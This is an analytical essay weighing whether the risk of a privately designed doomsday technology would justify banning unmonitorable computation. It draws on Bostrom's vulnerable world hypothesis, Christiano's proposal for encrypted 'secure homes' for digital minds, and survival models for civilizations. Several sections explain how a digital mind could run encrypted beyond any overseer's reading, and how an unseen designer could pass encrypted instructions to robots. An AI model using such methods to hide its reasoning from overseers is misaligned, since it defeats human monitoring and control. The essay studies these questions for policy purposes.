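# Would the risk of a privately designed doomsday technology justify banning computation that no one can monitor?

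## The vulnerable world hypothesis and minds that cannot be read

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, at some level of technology, civilization is very likely to suffer devastation unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it and stated it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which concerns human beings who get hold of dangerous tools. A smaller body of writing concerns digital minds, which are minds that run as software, whether emulated human brains or artificial systems. Some of it describes how one might encrypt such a mind so that the computer's owner cannot read its thoughts.

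Together these ideas suggest an argument for a ban. If one mind could design a civilization-ending technology in private, it may seem that no society should let minds run where no overseer can read them. No standard text states the argument in that form. It is a reconstruction that combines the danger Bostrom describes with the idea of privacy from writers who wanted to protect digital people from abuse, and the link between them needs its own defense.

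### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and the rest are various shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because nothing can be un-invented, so humanity's strategy amounts to hoping that the urn holds no black balls. He thinks none has turned up more because of luck than wise policy. He uses the word "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas and procedures as well as machines, so a black ball could be a piece of knowledge that a mind might arrive at just by thinking.

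His main illustration is a counterfactual history he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". This irritated Szilard, and he thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that a battery, a metal object and some glass, put together in the right way, had been enough.

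If nuclear bombs had been easy to make, Szilard would have wanted to keep the method secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, many dismissed physicists would have guessed at the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method anyway. Confiscating glass and batteries would have left shards and hidden stocks everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, people flee the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance, with summary execution for possessing the wrong materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one. Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, but nobody knew that beforehand.

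The exact hypothesis is a conditional. If technology keeps advancing, humanity will sooner or later acquire capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
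- Limited capacity for global governance. There is no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when they think their vital security is at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

"Devastation" also has a numerical definition, which is any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP lasting over a decade. That share of the population is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

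This threshold is severe but well short of extinction. Bostrom deliberately set it at the level of harm where even people who distrust surveillance or world government might reasonably accept them, and he mentions a separate, stricter version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe. Anyone who cites the ordinary version to support a ban is therefore citing a claim about disasters that civilization might survive, while calling a technology "civilization-ending" assumes something stronger.

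He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He leaves those other reasons almost entirely aside.

### Type-1 vulnerabilities

Bostrom classifies "easy nukes" as a Type-1 vulnerability. A vulnerability of this type exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more damage a single incident does, the harder it can be to cause and still qualify.

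Two of Bostrom's scenarios hold the difficulty of making a weapon fixed and vary the damage it does. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. A well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous in that world, but most cities would probably escape, and Bostrom thinks the case might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team working for a year makes a biological agent that can kill billions after release at a single point. One success anywhere would be enough to destroy civilization, and he expects that this would probably happen within a few years. He points out that some groups have been willing to try, such as Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

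The original easy nukes case reaches the same result in a different way. A person who can build one city-destroying bomb cannot wreck civilization alone, since carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught would still be very hard. But if anyone can build one, hundreds of people may each destroy a city without ever having heard of one another. Bostrom expects this because, in a large enough population, somebody will take almost any action, however self-defeating, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what happens. Even if the fraction of such people is tiny (he finds more than one in a million plausible), their absolute number may still be too large. The threat of punishment does little to deter people who accept their own ruin as part of the plan.

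Bio-doom is the closer model for private design, because a mind designing out of sight is most alarming when a single success is enough to cause catastrophe.

Bostrom's other types of vulnerability do not depend on a few malicious people. In Type-2a, powerful actors have incentives to use devastating force, as when a nuclear first strike looks safe. In Type-2b, very many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up, as in a worse version of global warming. In Type-0, people devastate civilization by accident with a technology whose risk they failed to see.

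Bostrom sees preventive surveillance, monitoring meant to stop an act before it happens, as the only broad remedy within a state for Type-1 vulnerabilities in general. In the "High-tech Panopticon" he imagines, everyone wears cameras and microphones, which record hands, objects and voices. These devices could not film a person who lives inside a computer, so an overseer who wanted to know what that person was making would have to read the computation itself.

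### Christiano's secure home

In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives the fullest proposal for making such a reading impossible. He worries that a digital person who runs as software on someone else's hardware has no control over that hardware, and that whoever obtains the person's code could run any number of copies in horrible conditions. So he looks for a way to rewrite the code so that the person keeps control over their surroundings, and over whether anyone may copy or rewind them, even when an adversary has the code.

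Christiano begins with a "home", a simple virtual environment that its occupant controls in detail. The occupant decides whether and how to hear messages from outside, can visit virtual worlds that other people run and leave them quickly, and can pause for as long as they like. They also have private storage and computers. Christiano says a home could use terabytes of memory and teraflops of computing power (trillions of arithmetic operations a second) before it added much to the cost of running a human-like mind. He intends these resources to give the occupant a life of relative luxury, but the occupant could also use them to design technology in private.

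The next stage is to scramble the person and the home together into a single program, distribute that program, and destroy any unprotected copies. The scrambled program carries a secret cryptographic key inside it and advances the occupant's life one step at a time:

1. The host, meaning whoever runs the hardware, supplies an input, such as a message from outside, along with the encrypted state left over from the previous step.
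2. The program checks the signature on that state, so that a state the host has tampered with will not run, and decrypts it.
3. It computes the next moment. If C is the rule that governs person and home, S the current state and x the input, the program works out (S′, y) = C(S, x), where S′ is the new state and y is whatever the occupant sends out.
4. It encrypts and signs S′ and returns it to the host together with y.

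The host therefore sees the inputs it supplied, the outputs, and the ciphertext between them, which it can use only to compute the next step. It may learn little even from the outputs, because the occupant can hold encrypted conversations with people elsewhere. A mind in such a home is an encrypted mind, and the process that runs it is unmonitorable computation. Neither the host nor anyone else with full access to the machine can read the mind's states or the content of the computation.

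The host keeps cruder powers. It can stop the program, start extra copies, or save a snapshot and run it again on different inputs. Christiano takes rewinding seriously because an attacker could try a billion inputs on the same snapshot until one produced the desired response. He proposes a small tamper-resistant device that holds a signing key and a counter. The device signs each input together with the current count, then raises the count by one, and the program accepts only inputs signed with the right count. As long as the device is sound, each moment of the occupant's life can happen only once. He also sketches a version with simpler hardware and a more speculative one that uses quantum computers.

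He lists other ways the scheme could fail. Someone may break the cryptography, or a bug in the home's software may leak the code. An outsider may also persuade the occupant to hand the code over, which cryptography can't prevent.

### Encryption, obfuscation and secure hardware

Three technologies figure in proposals of this kind, and they hide different things from different people.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on data that stay encrypted throughout. A client encrypts some numbers, keeps the key, and sends the ciphertexts to a server, which adds and multiplies them. When the client decrypts the result, it matches, at least approximately, what the same arithmetic on the unencrypted numbers would have produced. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) run a language model this way in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*. Their server cannot read the prompt or any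 intermediate result that depends on it. But it holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, in readable form, so whoever runs the server can inspect and copy the model. The client can decrypt and read the answer.

Program obfuscation is meant to hide how a program works. Christiano relies on a kind called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if you take two programs of the same size that perform the same task and scramble one of them, nobody can feasibly tell which one you scrambled. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve 'Crown Jewel' of Cryptography* (2020) gives the example of a banking program that contains a password. If another program could do the same job without exposing the password, the scrambled banking program must hide it too, because otherwise people could tell the two apart. In 2001, seven researchers proved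 that a stronger kind of obfuscation, under which a program would reveal nothing beyond its outputs, is impossible in general. Candidates for the weaker kind appeared from 2013, but other researchers kept breaking them until 2020, when Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built one on assumptions that cryptographers had long used and studied.

If a mind is protected only by homomorphic encryption, someone outside it holds the key, and a court or a thief could get it from them. Obfuscation lets the program carry its own key, so there may be nobody outside who could hand it over.

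Secure hardware is more practical. A locked-down chip keeps data encrypted except in a protected area, often called an enclave, where it processes them unencrypted. It can also issue a signed statement of which software it ran. Since the chip does ordinary arithmetic, it avoids most of the extra computation that the other methods require. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2025) describes Apple's version, built to process data from people's phones on Apple's servers. He judges it a "vastly weaker guarantee than encryption", because its safety depends on getting a lot of complicated engineering right. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, gives good reason to agree with him. It reports a three-minute attack that defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers, in which someone who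 has already compromised the core of the operating system places a small, cheap piece of hardware between a memory chip and its slot.

An overseer with full access to the machine could do the same, so such an enclave hides a mind from a casual host but does not make the computation strictly unmonitorable.

### What exists, and what it costs

No encrypted mind exists. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the digital people in Christiano's post are hypothetical. Researchers do run language models under homomorphic encryption, but those models are small by current standards and very slow, and the server can read their weights.

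The first limitation that Christiano listed in 2021 was computational overhead. He estimated that indistinguishability obfuscation slows a program by a factor nearer to ten billion than to ten. On the same hardware, a mind slowed by ten billion would need more than three centuries for one second of thought. To reduce the overhead, he proposed obfuscating only a small controller and running most of the computation under homomorphic encryption, with the controller verifying and decrypting the results. He guessed that homomorphic encryption would eventually require between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary computing. If researchers could exploit the special structure of a brain simulation, he would not have been surprised if the whole construction slowed a person down by a factor of only two, although he also found ten or ten thousand quite plausible. He expected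 the overhead to fall far enough for some digital people to use the scheme, but probably never far enough for most.

*FHECore* (Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown under homomorphic encryption at two to five orders of magnitude, even for simple functions. At those rates, an hour of thought would take between about four days and eleven years.

*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes the closest thing to a program left alone to think under encryption. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and feeds each token back in to produce the next. Earlier encrypted systems had to send every result back to the client, who decrypted it, chose the token and returned it. Kanpak and Unat keep the whole loop on the server, which selects each token in encrypted form and cannot read it,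 while the client stays offline until the end. With GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, each new token takes 544 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip, down from 4,715 before they optimized the process. Each ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications, and most of those 544 seconds go on bootstrapping, the operation that restores the allowance.

Single passes through larger models are becoming feasible. Fan and colleagues put a 128-token input through Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, in 366 seconds on one H100. Special-purpose chips may reduce the time further. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports a research processor that performs the underlying operations between 1,074 and 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core server processor. The gain over a graphics processor such as the H100 would be smaller, because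 the server processor is a general-purpose chip.

Obfuscation, which Christiano needs for the controller, is much further behind. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a way to carry out one of its most demanding steps with far less computation, but a version revised in June 2026 still describes obfuscation as "far from practical". The 2026 roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, a project from a research group linked to the Ethereum blockchain, set the goal of obfuscating and running a program that accepts at least 64 bits of input, enough for eight characters of text.

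## The argument for a ban, premise by premise

Suppose that encrypted minds become cheap enough for many people to run. The case for forbidding them, along with every other computation that no overseer can read, then goes as follows:

1. Some technology may let a single actor devastate civilization.
2. Among a large number of private minds, at least one would use such a technology if it could.
3. A mind can do all the design work inside a computation.
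4. Nobody could stop the attack in time except by reading that computation.
5. The harm that a ban would avert outweighs what the ban would cost.
6. Therefore nobody may run unmonitorable computation.

Premises 1 and 2 draw on Bostrom. Premises 3 and 4 are additions. Without them, the argument supports only surveillance of people, which is as far as Bostrom's own argument goes. Premise 5 is a judgment that he explicitly leaves open.

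Even premise 1 is narrower than his hypothesis. A Type-2 vulnerability, such as a safe first strike, would make the hypothesis true even if no lone mind could cause devastation. The premise is true only if there is a technology like the one in "moderately easy bio-doom", where one success is enough to cause devastation.

Nobody can show in advance that such a technology exists, but the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) illustrates the possibility in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But once their chemists learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, anyone could ignite the sand. Magnesium burns hot enough to break oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so the fire would sustain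 itself and spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The example shows how a civilization could be vulnerable with nothing in its past to suggest it, though it gives no evidence that Earth is like this.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks it very likely that artificial superintelligence would find "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. He admits that people's intuitions about this depend heavily on their training. A common objection is that if wrecking a planet were easy, nature would have done it by accident long ago. Nielsen answers that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, even over billions of years, while someone who understands matter can search for the dangerous arrangements on purpose. A hidden designer would be doing this kind of search. Nielsen prefers to ask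 how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with its technology and institutions, including its defenses.

Premise 2 applies Bostrom's apocalyptic residual to software. His definition of the semi-anarchic default condition assumes a "recognizably human" spread of motives. Emulated people would have that spread, but artificial minds might not. If a company ran a million copies of one even-tempered system, their motives might vary far less than those of a million people. Bostrom thought that changing people's motives held little promise against Type-1 vulnerabilities, short of re-engineering human nature across the globe. Changing motives is less far-fetched for artificial minds, because developers do engineer the nature of the minds they build, but encryption would keep outsiders from checking how well they had done it. The premise also depends on the number of minds, because a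 rare motive only matters in a large enough population.

### From an idea to an attack

There are four steps between a private thought and a catastrophe, and the argument treats them almost as one:

- Thinking of a design. Szilard did this on his walk.
- Completing it, so that somebody has instructions precise enough to follow.
- Building the thing, which takes materials, equipment and hands of some kind.
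- Releasing or detonating it.

Premise 3 covers only thinking up a design and completing it, and nuclear history shows that a completed design can still be far from a weapon. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. According to Nielsen, the remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. These did not lead to bombs, because the bottleneck is fissile material, which the nuclear states still control fairly well. The "easy nukes" scenario has no such bottleneck, so whoever has the instructions practically has the weapon. A ban on private thinking makes most sense for technologies like that.

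Biology offers the best reason to think a mind could complete a design without outside help. Nielsen says many groups are working toward a model that takes a description of a virus's properties and returns a design with instructions for making it. Some of the experts he has talked to are skeptical, and others are convinced. Protein design is furthest along, and virus design lags behind it. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a recent model, was trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. Its makers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the model is very poor at generating viruses that infect humans. Nielsen thinks further training on the missing viruses would almost certainly remove this safeguard. If he is right, a hidden designer would need data as well as intelligence, but it could copy public data into its private storage.

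Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, is evidence against the premise. The designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would stay inert. Some of the best physicists in the world missed the error until the bomb went off. A mind that never leaves its computer cannot run such a test. It would have to use measurements that people had already made or ask someone outside to make new ones, in which case at least part of the work would no longer be private. But the mistake made the explosion bigger, so an untested design could still be dangerous. The doubtful word in premise 3 is "all", which may be right for a weapon that follows from known science but wrong for one that depends on a fact nobody has measured.

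If the weapon is software, the designer can also build it inside the computation, and then only has to release it. The essay *Why Civilization Goes Virtual* (2026) treats such attacks as more manageable than physical ones. Matter and energy in the physical world are there for anyone to use, whereas a virtual world's platform allocates memory, computing power and bandwidth, and can cap them or cut them off when something starts to spread.

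For physical weapons, the essay proposes a safeguard that contradicts premise 4. Digital minds would think, talk and run simulations unwatched, but robots and laboratories would act on their requests only after a slow, logged approval process, and several independent minds would share control of each robot body. Reviewers would then have a chance to stop a hidden designer after it completed a design and before the weapon was built, without reading its thoughts. That chance would depend on how well they could recognize a dangerous request.

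### Why there is no screen to watch

Bostrom also aims to stop attacks at the building stage. He wants states to be able to intercept anyone who "begins preparing" an act of mass destruction, and his High-tech Panopticon illustrates how they might do it.

Everybody wears the cameras and microphones in a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name Bostrom says he made Orwellian on purpose. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI reviews them in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names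 until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and human overseers watch the officers.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. He offers this figure as a condition for affordability, not as the price of an existing technology. At that price, he thinks, the system would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

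He acknowledges that encryption and anonymity tools make it less clear how well states will be able to monitor the digital world, but he thinks that sufficiently good surveillance of the physical world would make up for this. The authorities in the Panopticon would not need to break encryption, because they could see whatever people typed and whatever appeared on their screens. This is a sound point about human beings, because encryption protects a message in transit or in storage, but people have to write and read it unencrypted, and a camera can record it when they do.

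An encrypted mind has no such ends. Someone living in one of Christiano's secure homes could read a paper on virology, sketch a molecule, notice a mistake and correct it, and each of these events would be a change in the encrypted state that the host stores between steps. The page, the reader's eyes and the reader's thoughts about the page all belong to a single program, so the reader can see the page without anything becoming visible outside that program. A camera in the data center would record only the processors running it.

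The LessWrong writer jessicata, in *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that a digital mind could probably be conscious while running under homomorphic encryption. The argument for a ban does not depend on this, because an unconscious program could also design a pathogen. An overseer looking at ciphertext could not tell whether it hid a person, an unconscious designer or a payroll calculation. The conclusion therefore covers computation in general, although the worry began with minds.

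The overseer can no longer watch the hidden designer think or complete the design. If the designer then needs a person to mix chemicals, that person needs readable instructions, and the overseer can see both the instructions and the chemicals through the freedom tag. If it uses a robot controlled by another encrypted mind, the instructions may stay encrypted all the way to the motors, and the first thing anyone can see is an arm moving. Bostrom says the feasibility of interception depends on how long deployment takes, how observable it is, and whether anyone can tell it apart from permitted behavior. The strength of premise 4 depends on the same factors. If building the weapon takes a year, as in "moderately easy bio-doom", a good Panopticon has a year to detect it. Reading the mind becomes necessary when the weapon can be built quickly, when the work looks innocent, or when nobody is watching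 the physical world closely.

### Acting before the danger appears

Bostrom doubts that someone who accepts all of this could safely wait to act until a specific black-ball technology came into view. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, and more time to win political support, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead. In his example, a leading laboratory publishes a paper in *Science*, and a week later a blogger explains how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. There might even be no usable warning, if people deny the danger or if explaining it would spread the recipe.

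He also doubts that a visible danger would lead to action. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear weapons might annihilate them. They could have removed most of the risk and saved trillions of dollars by scrapping most of the weapons, but after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

So he suggests that a state might build the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance and leave it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and grants that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. Safeguards might reduce the risk, for example by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could keep a government from starting a worse one in a panic.

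The standby option works for cameras, which can be installed and left switched off, but not for encrypted minds. Once a mind is running in a secure home, nobody outside has the key, so the authorities cannot start reading it in an emergency. A government that could reach every host could halt all such minds, but halting them would not reveal what they were working on or recall designs they had already sent out. Anyone who wants the option of reading minds in an emergency therefore has to forbid unreadable ones beforehand. This is the best argument for an early rule, and it supports a milder rule than constant surveillance, one that requires minds to remain readable even if the authorities hardly ever read them.

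The timing argument shows that a rule should exist before cheap encrypted minds become common, but legislators can wait for now, provided that someone tracks the cost of running such minds. Although a recipe for mass destruction could turn up without notice, as in Bostrom's example of the blogger, there would almost certainly be warning before encrypted minds became cheap. Encrypted computation is still so slow that legislators would probably see the cost of running it fall for years before anyone could run a private designer.

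### One permissive country

Bostrom writes that if a biological weapon could kill billions in a single use, it would be "unacceptable" for even one state to lack the machinery of surveillance and control, or some other way to prevent misuse with nearly perfect reliability. Even if a state refused because its constitution protects privacy, and was otherwise admirably governed, he would compare it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that it would expose the rest of the world to a far larger risk. This is one reason he pairs preventive policing with global governance. Under his hypothesis, the rules could come from a treaty body or from a single superpower strong enough to force them on everyone else.

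Computation makes the problem worse because a digital mind can move to a country with a lenient government as a file, while a terrorist has to travel there with equipment and colleagues. A secure home is meant to work even on an enemy's hardware, so the mind could use any sufficiently powerful computer in any country that would accept it. Governments have also failed at something like this before. Bostrom mentions that several US agencies tried to block the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Nielsen remarks that surveillance is much more naturally a monopoly than computation is. That may encourage someone who hopes to watch laboratories, but a ban on unmonitorable computation would require control over the computers.

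Some restrictions would still be useful even if one refuge remained. If devastation takes hundreds of separate attackers, as in "easy nukes", a small refuge may not hold enough of them. If one success is enough, the restrictions still reduce the number of hidden designers, but the refuge is an obvious destination for those who most want privacy. The countries that enforced the ban would bear its full burden and remain exposed to attack.

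### A reason, a presumption or a ban

People who find the premises plausible may still disagree about which of at least three conclusions follows. The weakest is that there is some reason to monitor private computation. A stronger one is a presumption against private computation, under which anyone who wants to run an unreadable program must show that it is safe. The strongest is the absolute ban in line 6.

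There is some reason for monitoring if the first four premises might be true. Bostrom says that the hypothesis supports surveillance roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true. The reason for reading minds must be weaker, because it also depends on the two added premises. Suppose someone gives even odds that a suitable technology exists, even odds that a mind could design it unaided if it does, and one chance in five that only reading the mind would then stop the attack. Even if some private mind is certain to try, the chance that all of this holds is 5 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the case weakens as premises are added. The case doesn't disappear, though, because a 5 percent chance of losing 15 percent of humanity would be among the most serious risks that any government deals with.

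A presumption requires premise 5 to hold in ordinary cases. It allows exceptions, such as a program too small to contain a designer or one whose results cannot reach a laboratory. Anyone seeking an exception would have to prove that their program qualifies without revealing its content, which may be difficult.

Premise 5 does not justify an absolute ban. It compares the total harm a ban would prevent with the total harm it would do, but a ban could be better than doing nothing and still be worse than a third policy. A rule that exempted weak computers, for example, might prevent nearly all the same disasters and do far less harm. An absolute ban requires the further premise that every possible exemption does more harm than good. Someone might defend this premise for a world in which a single success is fatal and any private computer could run a system capable of designing the technology.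 But even there, an exemption is harmful only to the extent that it adds risk, and exempting pocket calculators would add none. The case for an absolute ban depends mostly on this further premise, and nothing in Bostrom's paper supports it.

### What Bostrom did and did not claim

Bostrom draws only a limited conclusion, and it concerns surveillance in general. His paper "offers no judgment" on whether the arguments for surveillance and global governance outweigh those against. He lists several objections, including that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people guarded and conventional. He says he discusses the objections only briefly because they are already well known, not because he thinks they are weak.

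Bostrom has said similar things in interviews. In *How civilization could destroy itself*, a 2019 TED conversation, he stressed the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of mass surveillance, and said he was "just pointing out" that it might be part of the only way to survive a black ball. When UnHerd asked him what existential risk meant, his examples included a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow. So by his own account, mass surveillance can lead to the same class of catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

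Many readers have still taken Bostrom to recommend the Panopticon. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok (2022) refers to "Bostrom's plan" and says Bostrom presents global surveillance as a one-size-fits-all antidote, though he grants that Bostrom does not claim the plan would be desirable all things considered. The Conversation's *climate crisis and the dangers of tech obsessed long termism* simply says Bostrom proposes it. After the TED interview, Futurism reported that Bostrom seemed to think being watched was better than civilization ending, and then quoted his caveat about the risks.

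These readings have some basis in his paper, although they are wrong about his overall verdict, since he gives none. In the summary at the head of the paper, he states that a general capacity to deal with technologies that suddenly democratize mass destruction "would need" ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance. This is a strong claim, made without much hedging, but it is conditional. He describes what protection would require and leaves open whether it would be worth that surveillance.

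Nielsen takes a middle position, treating the Panopticon as an extreme solution best considered if the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. The first condition fits Bostrom's view that the case for surveillance grows with the probability of the hypothesis. But waiting until the technology is imminent fits badly with the timing argument, since it may then be too late to start surveillance.

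Bostrom does not propose reading minds or banning encryption on any of these readings, and one passage in his paper makes his argument seem to support the ban even less. He specifies there that his hypothesis supports policing able to suppress activities that a very large majority of the population strongly disapproves of. That covers releasing a plague but not thinking in private, which a ban would have to suppress in everyone, including the many minds that would never design a weapon.

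## How many hidden designers it takes

Most private minds would never design a weapon, so the number a society could allow depends on how often one would succeed. Research on extraterrestrial life provides a simple way to relate the two numbers. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, John Sotos (2019) asked how long a civilization is likely to last once many of its members can engineer organisms. A short lifetime would help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has found any sign of other civilizations even though the universe seems to have plenty of room for them.

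### A model with two numbers

In Sotos's model, E is the number of actors able to end civilization, and P is each one's probability of doing so in a given year. The chance that one actor does not end civilization that year is therefore 1 − P. If P is the same for every actor, E and P stay constant, and the actors behave independently, the chance that none of them ends civilization is (1 − P)^E over one year and (1 − P)^(Ey) over y years.

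Median survival is the value of y at which that last probability equals one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln 2 / (−E ln(1 − P)). When P is small, −ln(1 − P) is almost exactly P, so the median is about 0.7/(EP). The mean is longer, about 1/(EP), because a few civilizations last a very long time. Half of all civilizations outlive one median lifetime, a quarter outlive two, and only about one in 10^24 outlives 80, which is why Sotos thinks the model could explain why we see no sign of other civilizations.

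Sotos estimated E by searching PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, where he counted about 180,000 authors with five or more relevant papers. He finds that median survival ranges from decades to centuries, even with values of P that he considers optimistic. If E is 180,000, a P of one in ten million gives a median of 39 years, and a P of one in a hundred million gives 385 years.

The author count is a weak proxy for E. Probably none of those scientists could end civilization today, so the true E may be close to zero. It could grow far larger than 180,000 if the necessary skills become common. The value of P isn't based on any data.

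*Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) presents an earlier, similar model about aliens. In it, any species that reaches its space-faring age soon uses its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetics, and then some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Cooper assumes a population of 10 billion and a probability of one in ten million per person per year, and calculates a mean survival of about 8,000 years.

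Those figures look inconsistent with Sotos's formula. Ten billion people at one in ten million each would produce a thousand attackers a year, and if every attack were fatal, civilization would last about nine hours on average. For it to last 8,000 years on average, only about one attack in eight million can be fatal. Cooper's one in ten million must be the rate at which people attack, whereas Sotos's P is the rate at which they succeed. In Sotos's terms, Cooper's P is roughly 10^-14.

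The two models therefore give enormously different estimates of the danger from any one person. Both calculate what follows from chosen values of E and P rather than forecasting, and the authors had to choose P without being able to measure it.

### The tolerable number

The formula also gives E for a guessed value of P and a level of risk that a society would accept over a century. For a 1 percent risk, (1 − P)^(100E) must equal 0.99, so E ≈ 0.0001/P. The table shows E for several values of P, along with the share of a population of 10 billion minds that could be hidden.

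| P (per mind per year) | Median survival with 180,000 actors | Hidden designers for a 1 percent risk per century | Share of 10 billion minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 4 years | 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 385 years | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,850 years | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 385 million years | 10 billion | all of them |

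If P is one in a billion, a society of 10 billion minds could let one in 100,000 think in private. It could let everyone do so only if P were about 10^-14, which is close to the value implied by Cooper's figures. There is therefore little reason to restrict private thought if Cooper's figures are right, but reason to forbid nearly all of it if Sotos's are.

A 1 percent risk per century is large. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, so a 1 percent chance of it means 12 million expected deaths. A society that would accept only a tenth of that risk could allow only a tenth as many hidden designers.

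The table also assumes that watched minds pose no danger. If an overseer misses some dangerous ones, a ban would remove only the extra risk that hidden minds pose compared with watched ones.

Rationing privacy also raises the problem of who would get it. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, compares two imaginary worlds to show that who holds the weapons matters as much as how many there are. Suppose that one mind in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which makes 10,000 minds in a population of 10 billion. If the state offers 100,000 private places to whoever asks first, and those 10,000 are the keenest applicants, they will fill a tenth of the places. The average P among hidden minds would then be 100,000 times the population average, and the calculation that allowed 100,000 places would no longer apply. A lottery would avoid this. So would making privacy so common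 that wanting it was no evidence of anyone's intentions, but that requires a tiny P to begin with.

### What goes into P

For a hidden designer, P is the product of four probabilities:

P = m × a × r × d

Here m is the chance that a mind sets out to destroy civilization in a given year. If it does, a is the chance that it completes a working design. If it has a design, r is the chance that somebody or something builds the weapon and releases it successfully. After the release, d is the chance that defenses fail. Sotos counts only capable actors in E. Here E counts every hidden mind, capable or not, so P has to include ability.

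Because the factors multiply, small reductions in several of them can greatly reduce P. Suppose one mind in ten million makes an attempt each year and each of the other three factors is one in ten. Then P is one in ten billion, and the tolerable number rises from 1,000 to a million. These values are invented, but they show how much someone can overstate the danger by treating the frequency of the motive as the frequency of catastrophe.

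Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, money and members with scientific training. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) write that its leader came to believe the group must incite the coming apocalypse. The group even sought a device for making earthquakes. Yet *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) reports that its biological attacks in 1993 failed so completely that investigators identified them only later. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed thirteen people. For Aum, m was close to one, and the other factors kept the death toll down.

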